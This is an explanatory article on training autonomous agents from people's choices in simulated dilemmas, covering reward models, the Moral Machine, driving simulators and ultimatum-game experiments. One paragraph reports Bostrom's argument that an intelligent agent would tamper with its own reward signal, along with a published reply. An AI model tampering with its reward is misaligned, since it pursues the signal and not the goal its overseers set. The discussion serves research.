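# Training autonomous agents on the choices people make in simulated dilemmas

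## How a player's choice becomes a machine's behaviour

Machine ethics is the study of how machines that act on their own can come to behave ethically. In one method, people play a simulated dilemma, a game or simulation in which every option means giving up something a person cares about. Players might decide whom a car hits, how to split a sum of money, or whether to help a rival to their own disadvantage. Researchers record these choices and use them to train an autonomous agent. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define autonomy in robots as the capacity to perceive the environment and pursue objectives without direct outside guidance, and this definition applies well enough to software.

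*TrolleyMod v1.0* (Behzadan, Minton and Munir, 2018) describes a driving game that records players' choices in a series of dilemmas. It runs on CARLA, an open-source simulator for research on self-driving cars. The car accelerates by itself, and the player can only swerve left or right. Victims stand on both sides of the road, and the experimenter can add invisible barriers so that the car has to hit somebody or something. If the player still misses every target, the program resets the car's direction and waits for the next collision. On impact, the program extracts details of whatever the car struck. For a pedestrian, these include age, gender, the size of the group the person stood in, and special traits such as pregnancy or disability. The program writes the results to a file after the last dilemma.

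A machine could learn from this record that a certain player, faced with two groups of people, hit one and spared the other, but not whether the player hesitated or even saw both groups. This kind of record is a pairwise choice, in which a person picks one of two options or outcomes over the other.

Simulators can record much more. In *DISC*, Senthil Kumar, Thalapanane and colleagues (2025) had 110 people in virtual-reality headsets drive through twelve short traffic scenarios, and logged position, speed, brake force, steering angle and gaze direction. The 1,205 drives produced about 2.5 million sets of readings, or roughly 2,100 per drive of 30 to 45 seconds. A recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them is called a demonstration. The scenarios in DISC were traffic hazards, such as a deer on the road or a car running a red light, rather than moral dilemmas, but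 similar equipment works for both. In *Simulation Framework for Driving Data Collection and Object Detection Algorithms*, Govada (2020) connected a steering wheel and pedals to CARLA and logged data from the car's sensors during sample drives. Three of his four scenarios were unavoidable crashes modelled on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about a runaway tram that will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer.

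### What reinforcement learning does with a score

Engineers use four terms to describe how records like these become a machine's behaviour. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the car's speed, its lane and where people are standing. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. For example, "swerve with probability 0.7 when two people are ahead and one is to the side" is part of a policy. A reward function scores states and actions. It might give a car one point for every second of progress and subtract a hundred for a collision.

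Agents usually act many times in a row, so what counts is the total score over time. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, give the standard form of this total, the discounted return:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later and so on, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now is worth 8.1 now. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to increase this return. The agent acts, receives rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher returns. Someone has to supply the rewards, but doesn't have to specify the right action in any state.

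A crash dilemma ends at the impact, so the return is a single reward and the discount factor has no effect. Discounting can matter in games where some consequences come later. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) proposed training artificial agents in role-playing games like *Papers, Please*, where the player is an immigration officer who checks documents for a salary and has a family to feed. The officer can take bribes. He can also let in spies who want to bring down a corrupt government, a choice that has no immediate consequence but later helps decide how the game ends. If the reward counted money and the discounting were steep, an agent would presumably take the bribe every time, because the cash comes long before the trouble.

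### Four routes from choices to behaviour

Players' choices can enter training in four ways. Imitation learning adjusts the policy until it reproduces the demonstrated actions, without using a reward function. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes its use in tasks such as driving, where human demonstrations exist but a good reward function is hard to design. When the data are pairwise choices, engineers fit a reward model, which is a reward function that gives higher scores to what people picked, and then train a policy on it by reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from observed play a reward function under which the play would make sense, and an agent can then train on that function. Reward shaping keeps the task reward, which the designer wrote to score getting the job done, and adds a term to steer what the agent learns. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost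 Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derived that term from human conduct, assuming that most of what people do is ethical whatever goal they are pursuing.

Learning from people has been a minority approach in machine ethics, at least among researchers who use reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews work published up to January 2024. Its tables list 22 papers that changed the reward function to get ethical behaviour and eight that changed the policy. Thirteen took their ethics from human values or evaluations. Most of the others encoded a philosophical theory, usually some version of "minimise harm" or "follow these rules".

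In an invented example for comparing the routes, a car will hit two people if it stays in its lane and one if it swerves. One hundred people from two groups play the dilemma once each.

| | Swerve | Stay | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Group B | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| All | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A policy that copies these players as closely as possible swerves with probability 0.7. That rate matches neither group, since 90% of group A swerved and only 40% of group B did. A reward model fitted to the same hundred choices will score swerving above staying, and a policy that maximises the score then swerves every time, so the car never does what the thirty players who stayed chose. This result comes from the choice of training method, which the engineer may not have thought of as a moral choice, though some may think the result is right because the majority favoured swerving.

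A single dilemma gives inverse reinforcement learning little evidence for choosing between reward functions. One that penalises deaths would explain the seventy swerves, but so would one that gives points for turning the wheel. With reward shaping, the car's behaviour depends on the relative sizes of the task reward and the learned term. If the task reward gives 5 points for keeping to the lane and the learned term gives 3 for swerving, the car stays in its lane and hits two people, even though seventy of the hundred players chose to swerve.

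### Why designers want such data

Researchers train agents on players' choices largely because the alternatives are weak. Behzadan and colleagues regard moral principles as difficult, perhaps practically impossible, to specify formally, and point out that they vary between cultures and over time. Govada likewise argues that no set of rules will cover every crash. Researchers can seldom observe how people act in real dilemmas, which are rare and cannot be staged with live pedestrians. Ordinary driving data do not fill the gap because, as Senthil Kumar and colleagues observe, they come mostly from safe, typical traffic. Questionnaires are cheap and can reach many people, but Behzadan and colleagues thought the best-known one, the online Moral Machine, was too far removed from driving to yield rules a real car could use, which was part of their reason for building a simulator.

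Abel and colleagues had argued against rules in 2016. One of their examples was a robot architecture by Briggs and Scheutz. The robot checks each instruction against logical conditions, such as whether it knows how to carry out the instruction and whether doing so would violate a norm, and rejects the instruction if a condition fails. It cannot reason about a condition that nobody wrote down. Abel and colleagues proposed treating the correct ethical scoring as a hidden fact about the world that the agent must discover as it acts.

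Abel and colleagues tried this on a toy problem of Stuart Armstrong's called Cake or Death. An agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. It can bake a cake, worth 1 if baking is right; kill three people, worth 3 if killing is right; or ask somebody first. Baking straight away has an expected value of 0.5 and killing straight away 1.5. Asking and then acting on the answer has an expected value of 2, so the agent asks. This is sensible, but if there were nobody to ask, the same arithmetic would favour killing. No human subjects took part, and "ask" stood in for whatever channel would carry people's values to the machine. Abel and colleagues expected inverse reinforcement learning and algorithms that learn from human feedback to provide that channel. Their paper argues for the framework but leaves the channel unbuilt, a gap that players' choices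 might help fill.

Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a sufficiently intelligent agent of this kind would cheat by modifying its own reward signal. Abel and colleagues replied that this is a problem for an agent that maximises the rewards it observes. An agent that knows its reward function would use that function to judge any plan to tamper with the signal, and would see nothing to gain, because changing the signal would not change its goal. The reply seems right, but it depends on the reward function being correct. If the function comes from game records and is slightly wrong, the agent will steadily pursue the wrong goal.

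A year later, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) proposed training on dilemmas that people have labelled. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, they suggested describing each dilemma by its morally relevant features, asking people which action is right, and training a classifier to extend those judgments to new cases. For a car, the features might be the expected number of deaths under each action and who was at fault. For a kidney exchange, they might be how urgently a patient needs the organ and how likely the patient's body is to reject it. Part of the motivation was that separate rules for every setting do not generalise, while simply counting outcomes generalises easily but gives answers people reject. Most people, for example, think it immoral to take a healthy patient's organs even to save five others.

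Conitzer and colleagues use "dilemma" broadly, to include games about money. In the trust game, one player has $100 and can give any part of it back to the experimenter, who triples that amount and gives it to a second player. The second player can then return any amount to the first. If the first player gives up $50 and the second returns $75 of the resulting $150, the first ends with $125. A purely selfish second player would return nothing, and a first player who foresaw this would give nothing. In experiments, however, people in both roles generally give money. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that many second players feel it would be wrong to keep everything after the first player has trusted them. A designer might hope to learn this sort of consideration from how people play.

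They also saw that the way a researcher describes a dilemma can leave out what people care about. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person on its present track or, if somebody throws the switch, one person on another. The two options are symmetrical in the usual notation of game theory, yet many people think that throwing the switch is wrong. Similarly, in the car example above, a log that stores only the number of dead would record a choice between one death and two, and would omit that the one person dies because the driver turned the wheel. If that explains why 24 of the 40 players in group B stayed in their lane, an agent can't learn it from the log, however much it trains.

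Conitzer and colleagues wanted to ask people what is right, whereas the driving games record what people do with a second or two to decide. A person's answer might well differ from how they steer.

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) built 200 scenarios in which a car cannot brake in time and must keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. Two college-age raters with no training in ethics saw pairs of simulated outcomes and picked the more ethical one. A reward model fitted to their picks supplied 70% of the weight in the agent's reward, and hand-written safety constraints supplied the rest. The trained policy agreed with a simple rule, to minimise pedestrian casualties, in 42.5% of test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained on a reward they had designed themselves, agreement peaked at 90.3%.

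Mbrice and colleagues' explanation is that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to actively redirecting harm, and that the agent learned this faithfully. That may be so, but a preference for self-sacrifice doesn't obviously explain why the agent swerved right but never left, even though swerving left would have minimised casualties in half of the scenarios. They also report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the raters' preferences. With only two raters, it is hard to tell whether the agent's behaviour reflects a moral preference or a badly fitted reward model.

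## What dilemma games record and how far players' choices match conduct outside them

What a machine can learn from a simulated dilemma depends on what the player could see and do, and on whether the choice had real consequences. In some games, players click on the outcome they prefer. In others they steer, and a few games attach money or another real consequence to the choice. A designer who trains an agent on any of these records assumes that the players' choices resemble what people would do, or would think right, when the harm is real.

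### Clicking on an outcome

The Moral Machine is the best-known dilemma game in which players choose by clicking. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, collected on a website that opened in June 2016. Each screen shows two drawings of what could happen after a self-driving car's brakes fail. In one, the car stays on course and kills a group of one to five characters. In the other, it swerves and kills a different group. The visitor clicks on a drawing to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?"

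Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other twelve are split evenly among six attributes: the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number. Every dilemma also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The website draws from about 26 million possible dilemmas, too many to analyse one by one, so Awad and colleagues estimated the average effect of each attribute across all the others. For age the effect was 0.49, meaning that the chance of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the chance of sparing old ones. Exactly one group survives each dilemma, so the young must have survived about three times in four. The average would be the same if everybody favoured the young three times in four, or if half the visitors always favoured them and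 the other half ignored age.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and respondents there had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some countries under French influence. Respondents there had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people.

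Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. Awad and colleagues respond that the results are still consistent with what other researchers know about those countries. For example, the more a country's World Values Survey answers differ from those of the United States, the more its Moral Machine answers tend to differ too (a correlation of 0.49). This is decent evidence that the clicks were not random, but not evidence of how the same people would behave in a car.

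The game also simplifies the choice by assuming that every character's age and status, and who will die, are known for certain. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic and say they needed them to keep the project tractable.

### Steering towards someone

TrolleyMod, the driving game described in the last section, replaces the drawings with a road seen from the driver's seat and leaves little time to decide. Behzadan and colleagues wanted to measure how human drivers perform in real time, to give engineers a baseline for comparison with machines that most earlier tools could not provide. Their paper describes the software but reports no players' choices. As of 2018, they had not yet used the game to train agents, and connecting it to inverse reinforcement learning was first on their list of future work.

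*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier experiment in which participants controlled a virtual car and had to hit one of two obstacles. The program drew the obstacles at random from inanimate objects, animals and people. A simple model described the choices well by giving each kind of obstacle a single number, its "value of life", and comparing the two numbers. Participants chose less consistently under severe time pressure, which Pipa (2017), presenting the study at a conference, took as an argument for leaving such decisions to algorithms. This inconsistency is also a reason not to hurry players whose choices will train the algorithm, but TrolleyMod hurries them by design.

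Driving studies show that people weigh details a designer might not think to log. In another virtual driving study, Faulhaber and colleagues (2019) found that participants would rather hit a standing adult than a kneeling one, presumably because the kneeling adult would be hurt worse. If a log recorded both as "adult", this choice would look random. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, found people surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves, and also willing to drive onto a pavement if that saved more lives.

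### Choices that cost something

Nobody is hurt in either of these kinds of game, even when a player sacrifices himself in virtual reality. In games played for money or points, somebody does end up with less. These include the trust game from the last section, the ultimatum and dictator games, in which people divide a sum, and a kitchen game that a later section describes. These games also often record more than a click, which shows only which option a player preferred. If a player hands over $50 out of $100, the amount shows something about how much he cares.

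Crash dilemmas can have the same structure. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) gives an example with four car owners, each of whom programs a car to hit either a wall, endangering its driver, or five pedestrians. If all four choose the pedestrians, each gets 8 points. If only one chooses the wall, that owner gets 4 and the others get 12 each. If all four choose the wall, each gets 16. Choosing the wall lowers an owner's own score by 4 points and raises each of the other three owners' scores by 4. A purely selfish owner would therefore never choose it, even though all four score higher if they all choose the wall than if none of them does.

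De Melo and colleagues left the points out of most of their experiments. They cite evidence that people behave differently when moral values are at stake, and that attaching money to decisions about human life may be inappropriate. This seems to be a general difficulty with the third kind of game, because researchers can't make the stakes real when the subject is death, as they can when it is money. They can only simulate the deaths, with or without real payments tied to them.

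| | Clicking on an outcome | Steering in real time | Choosing with money or points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the player sees | Two drawings with certain results | A road, with people or objects ahead | The payoffs, or the rules that produce them |
| What the player may do | Pick one drawing | Swerve one way or the other | Keep, give or divert an amount |
| Who pays | Nobody | Nobody | The player or another person |
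| What the log holds | The pick and both groups' attributes | The thing struck, and sometimes the steering and speed | The amount and who received it |

### Hypothetical harm and real harm

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether hypothetical answers predict conduct by presenting students with a dilemma involving live mice. Each student entered a laboratory and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No shock ever came, but the students did not know this beforehand. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Of a separate group of 83 students who read a description of the same situation,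 34% said they would not press it.

People who faced the dilemma only on paper were about twice as likely to refuse to redirect the harm as those who faced a real one. This matters for agents trained on hypothetical choices, such as the one that apparently learned a preference for inaction from Mbrice and colleagues' two raters. If the result with mice also applies to crashes, that preference might have been weaker with real crashes.

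Bostyn and colleagues also asked whether a person's answers to standard dilemmas predict what that person does. All the students rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one to save several in ten hypothetical dilemmas. Those who rated sacrifice as more appropriate were more likely to say they would press the button in the written mouse dilemma (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relation). In the laboratory, the odds ratio was 1.35, statistically indistinguishable from no relation. However, students who approved of sacrifice in the hypothetical dilemmas doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable about it.

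The difference between 16% and 34% is a firmer finding than the claim that answers on paper do not predict action. The reported figures don't establish that the ratings predict one kind of choice better than the other, because the gap between the two odds ratios is smaller than its own standard error. The laboratory group also rated the dilemmas one to two weeks before seeing the mice, while the other group went straight from the ratings to the written version. Many students were unsure that the danger was real, and their average certainty that no shock would come was 55%. Bostyn and colleagues report that taking this scepticism into account did not change their results, and most of the students did find the decision very uncomfortable.

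Other comparisons with real stakes are partly consistent with it. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that they had published such comparisons in 2014. In one experiment from that group, participants' choices determined whether an actual donation to an orphanage in northern Uganda would lose meals meant for one child or for five. More of them acted to save the five than in the usual trolley story. But *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* notes that the experiment also replaced workmen on a track with orphans, so realism need not be the reason. The setting can matter by itself. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, found that moving a hypothetical trolley problem into a more familiar context reversed the effect of the agent's role on people's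 judgments.

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) compared real and hypothetical choices between profit and another person's welfare. According to Bostyn and colleagues, people were more willing to harm others for money when the situation was real. People may be more willing to inflict harm in real situations than in hypothetical ones, whether the harm would save five mice or earn them money, which would fit both this result and the mouse experiment. Bostyn and colleagues speculate that hypothetical answers may serve partly to signal virtue. If they are right, a designer can't repair hypothetical data by shifting it towards saving more lives, because the same people may also be more selfish than they claim.

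A player's motive is also hard to infer from an action. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) criticises classifying "do something" as utilitarian (wanting the least total harm) and "do nothing" as deontological (thinking the harmful act is wrong in itself). A student who let the timer run out may have been following a principle or may have frozen.

### Does virtual reality close the gap?

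Virtual reality seems a useful compromise between written and real dilemmas, because people can act without hurting anyone. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (2025), a review of the field, reports that it gives people a sense of presence and increases emotional expression. Francis and colleagues (2016) based *Virtual Morality* on the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers is to push a large man off a bridge. Most people say they would disapprove of pushing him. According to Bostyn and colleagues, this study and an earlier one by Patil and colleagues (2014) both found that people sacrificed one to save several more often in virtual reality than in written dilemmas. The experiment with real mice found a shift in the same direction.

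*How does the method change what we measure?* (2019) reports two studies of traffic dilemmas in which virtual reality and text appeared to measure the same underlying thing, with only minor shifts in behaviour. Participants found it easier to put themselves in the naturalistic situation, rating this 5.1 out of 7 against 4.2 for text. It remained unclear whether they were also less inclined to favour inaction. The paper suggests that a driver who sees people on both sides may regard either option, including staying in lane, as actively causing harm.

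These results needn't conflict. Pushing a man off a bridge is very different from approving of it on a questionnaire, whereas turning a virtual steering wheel is perhaps not so far from clicking on a picture of a car that turns. This is mildly encouraging for designers of driving games, because it suggests that cheap text surveys recover much of what an expensive simulator would. However, agreement between two kinds of simulation doesn't show that either matches how people behave on real roads. The victims in virtual reality still aren't real, and Bostyn and colleagues had noted that no research showed that its results differ from written ones because it is more lifelike.

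### What moves a player's choice

Most of these games treat a collision as certain death, but De Melo and colleagues varied the risk. Their participants, recruited online in the United States, programmed a car that would meet five pedestrians in a tunnel. The car could hit the wall, risking the driver, or carry on into the pedestrians. In a first experiment with 94 people, the driver and pedestrians faced the same risk of serious injury, from 10% to 90%, and people chose the wall less often as the risk rose. In a later experiment with 276 new participants, the two risks were set separately. People were more willing to choose the wall when the driver's risk was low and when the pedestrians' risk was high.

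A third experiment asked 111 people how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before the car should choose the wall. The threshold rose with the driver's risk but always stayed below it. If five pedestrians each face a risk p of serious injury, the expected number of injuries among them is 5p, so someone who wanted only to minimise injuries would choose the wall once p exceeded one fifth of the driver's risk. When the driver's risk is 90%, this threshold is 18%. If the pedestrians' risk is then 10%, the expected injuries are 0.5 among the pedestrians and 0.9 for the driver, so minimising harm means driving on. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their label for the wall, "the utilitarian choice", becomes doubtful in such cases. A log that recorded only "wall" or "pedestrians" would not distinguish people who were minimising injuries from people who would spare the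 pedestrians whatever the risk to the driver.

In their fourth experiment, they told 200 people what others had supposedly chosen. The driver's risk was always 90%. One group heard that between 55% and 85% of earlier participants had chosen the wall, depending on the pedestrians' risk, and the other group heard figures between 5% and 35%. People who believed that others chose the wall chose it more often themselves. *What Might Sheep and Driverless Cars Have in Common?* (Blumenthal, 2021), an article from the University of Southern California, reports a rise from 30% to 50% in one simulation. Both groups heard about other people's choices, so the experiment can't separate the effect of generous examples from that of selfish ones.

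After 13 dilemmas, the Moral Machine shows visitors how their priorities compare with the average of everyone before them. They can then keep playing, but their later answers are no longer independent of other people's.

A player's role in the story also affects their choices. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019), Frank and colleagues ran seven studies in the United States and Denmark, designed to replicate the Moral Machine, and collected more than 12,000 decisions. Participants who imagined being the passenger were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than those who imagined being the pedestrian. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021) observes that this bias had limits, since most people sacrificed the passenger even from the passenger's point of view. A driving game puts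 every player in the driver's seat, so it records only choices made from inside the car.

### The same player on another day

A designer usually collects a person's choices once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) used choices between kidney patients to test whether people answer the same moral question the same way later. They warned that if answers are unstable, a machine could fail to match the preferences of the people who trained it. Each of their samples had fewer than 50 participants. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with results from 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

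In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session repeated six of the comparisons twice, with the order of features and the position of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise them. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

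Inconsistent answers limit what training can achieve. Suppose someone sees a comparison ten times and picks patient A eight times. A model that always gives the same answer can match at most eight of the ten choices, even if it has captured everything stable about the person. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Predictive error was 5% to 16% higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those stable on both.

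Some of this instability is noise and some may be moral learning. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features over time, while others seemed to vary at random. A machine should presumably ignore a lapse of attention but respect a change of mind, and the two can't be distinguished from the choices alone. The study was about kidneys, and people may choose more consistently in dilemmas about cars, or less consistently when they have a second to decide. The Moral Machine's 40 million decisions contain almost no information about whether people would repeat them, because there are 26 million possible dilemmas and a visitor will almost never see the same one twice.

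### What a forced choice hides

All of the crash games above make the player choose between victims, and TrolleyMod doesn't count misses. A player who thinks a car should ignore age and gender has no direct way to express that view in these games.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what people choose when, unlike players of the Moral Machine, they can opt for equal treatment. They asked people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each attribute. They gave 1,129 respondents two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. These respondents' answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, and 87.7% chose to save women. Another 1,223 respondents could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally, and 97.9% did so for men and women. Equal treatment was their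 most popular answer for every attribute except the number of lives.

In their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options mention killing and the third does not. They argued that the third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill" children and elderly people, and that fewer people might then have picked it. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, they reworded the third option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), although 53.1% now wanted it to spare people who were obeying the law. But Awad and colleagues point out that support for equality fell by 16 to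 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after the dilemmas, could set a slider for each attribute to show how much it ought to matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Most people did not choose the midpoint for age, species, number of lives or lawful crossing. It was the most common setting for gender, fitness, inaction and sparing pedestrians over passengers, where preferences in the dilemmas had been weak. The slider settings clearly conflicted with the dilemma choices only on social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but wanted equal treatment when asked directly.

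The sliders are a useful check, but the website initially set each one to an estimate of the visitor's preference based on the forced choices they had just made, which may have anchored people to those choices. Awad and colleagues tried to address this by separately analyzing people who had moved each slider, and the pattern held. The two teams broadly agree on gender: people want equal treatment when they can ask for it. They still disagree on age, and the wording of the question probably accounts for part of that.

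The gender result is more troubling for training. The forced choices would give an agent trained on them strong statistical support for killing men to save women, which nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's second group would object to.

### Whether such choices should guide policy

Some critics think that players' choices are the wrong starting point. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher whom Scientific American quoted in *Survey Polls the World*, complained that people recommend unethical actions, such as putting dogs ahead of criminals. The Moral Machine's ranking does place dogs slightly above criminals. People also contradict themselves. In earlier surveys of nearly 2,000 people by three of the Moral Machine's authors, participants said a car should value occupants and pedestrians equally, but would rather buy one that put its occupants first. Keeling (2017), a philosopher, objected to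 the virtual-reality work's argument that, because human moral judgments depend on context, manufacturers should program cars to follow them.

Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, there might have been a racial bias in the totals, but this would not mean that anyone wants racist cars on the road.

Awad and colleagues wrote in 2018 that policymakers should not treat players' choices as the final word, and that public preferences need not be the main arbiter of policy. They gave the example of a German ethics commission that in 2017 had ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age. They accept that a government may adopt such a rule against public opinion, but think it should expect to have to explain the rule and be ready for a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. In the reply they add that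 hypothetical choices are the only kind society can collect if it wants to settle the ethics of self-driving cars before they go on sale.

This is a reasonable defence of the Moral Machine as an opinion poll, because a minister who reads a poll can disregard the results about dogs and criminals. Training an agent directly on the same choices includes no comparable step for discarding those results unless the agent's designers add one.

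## How people choose when they know they are training a machine

A player who knows that a machine will learn from the game has an extra reason to choose differently, which is to influence what the machine learns. A team at Washington University in St. Louis and a team of economists in Germany and France have tested how people choose when they know this. Both used games about dividing money, in which being fair or generous cost the player real money.

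### What a refusal or a gift costs

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. According to *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game*, most proposers offer 40% to 50% of the total, and responders tend to reject offers below 30%. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who foresaw this would offer as little as possible.

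A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 also costs the proposer $8. Refusing must be worth at least $2 to that responder, but the choice doesn't show whether they wanted to avoid an unequal split or to punish the proposer.

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to split a sum of money, and the other can't refuse the split. A proposer in the ultimatum game may offer half for fear of a refusal, so a dictator's gift is better evidence of generosity. Several such choices together can put bounds on w, the weight the dictator puts on a euro for the receiver compared with a euro of his own. Suppose he gives up €1 so that the receiver gains €3, but won't give up €3 for the same gain. The first choice implies 3w > 1 and the second 3w < 3, so w lies between a third and 1.

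A machine could learn such prices from a log of play, provided that players choose in the log as they would anywhere else.

### Giving up money to teach fairness

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested that assumption with two online experiments. Every participant played 24 rounds as the responder, with $10 to divide in each. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other participants. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. In the first experiment, they told 110 people that their responses would train an AI, which they would face in a follow-up session some weeks later. As a reminder, these players saw a picture of a webcam captioned "Offer used to train AI" in every round. The 103 people in the control group also knew about the follow-up session but heard nothing about training.

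The players who were training the AI rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, and accepted fair offers about as often. The reported test statistics imply a modest difference on unfair offers of about 0.36 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much acceptance rates varied between players.

Self-interest could explain this behavior. The researchers paid a bonus of 5% of the player's earnings in one randomly chosen round, and promised 15% in the follow-up. Refusing a $2 offer cost a player at most 10 cents, while an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 could earn the player an extra 45 cents later.

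In the second experiment, 127 people trained an AI that they would meet themselves, 107 trained one that only other participants would meet, and 101 served as controls. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the controls, by about 0.62 standard deviations when training for themselves and 0.69 when training for others. They also accepted fewer fair offers, apparently because many turned down $4. The two training groups did not differ significantly, although they may have been too small to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want to make AI fair even when they gain nothing from it.

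The sacrifice was very small, however. If all six amounts came up equally often, a player who rejected every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents in expected bonus. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, and that players might have been returning a favour, assuming that others were training a fair AI for them. The webcam may also explain the result, since only the training groups saw it and people may behave more strictly when something reminds them that they are being observed.

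Players treated offers from the AI and from other people the same way. This is unusual, since *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* reports that responders reject significantly fewer offers when they think they are playing a computer. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their human proposers, shown as anonymous outlines, were too impersonal to make players angry.

A year later, the same researchers reported five experiments in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a university news article. The researchers again told some responders that their choices would train an AI proposer and told others nothing. Across the experiments, people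 changed how they played in order to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit directly.

The new finding was that people who had trained an AI kept to their altered way of playing even when the researchers invited them to play again and told them that this time no AI would learn from their choices. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. The first session might also have changed people's minds about which offers were acceptable, or they might have wanted to be consistent with what they had done before. In any of these cases, a designer can't measure ordinary behaviour in people who have already trained an AI, even by telling them truthfully that the training is over.

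Players in the 2024 experiments were not asked about their motives. According to WashU, Kool cautioned that players may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

### Intuition or deliberation

If players think ahead, they should train the machine differently depending on the role it will play. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, used this to separate self-interest from fairness. In three experiments, some participants were again responders, but the AI they trained would also be a responder in a follow-up session, answering proposals from them or from other participants. Participants who expected to make proposals to this AI had a selfish reason to accept low offers while training it, because they would profit if it learned to do the same. Accepting also earned them more money in the current round.

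Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues infer that people who train AI rely on intuition, driven by social norms, rather than on deliberation aimed at personal gain.

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that players are training a machine for their own profit. It is weaker evidence that the refusals are intuitive, because that reading assumes anyone who deliberated would have taken the money. A player might think carefully and still decide that a machine should refuse insulting offers.

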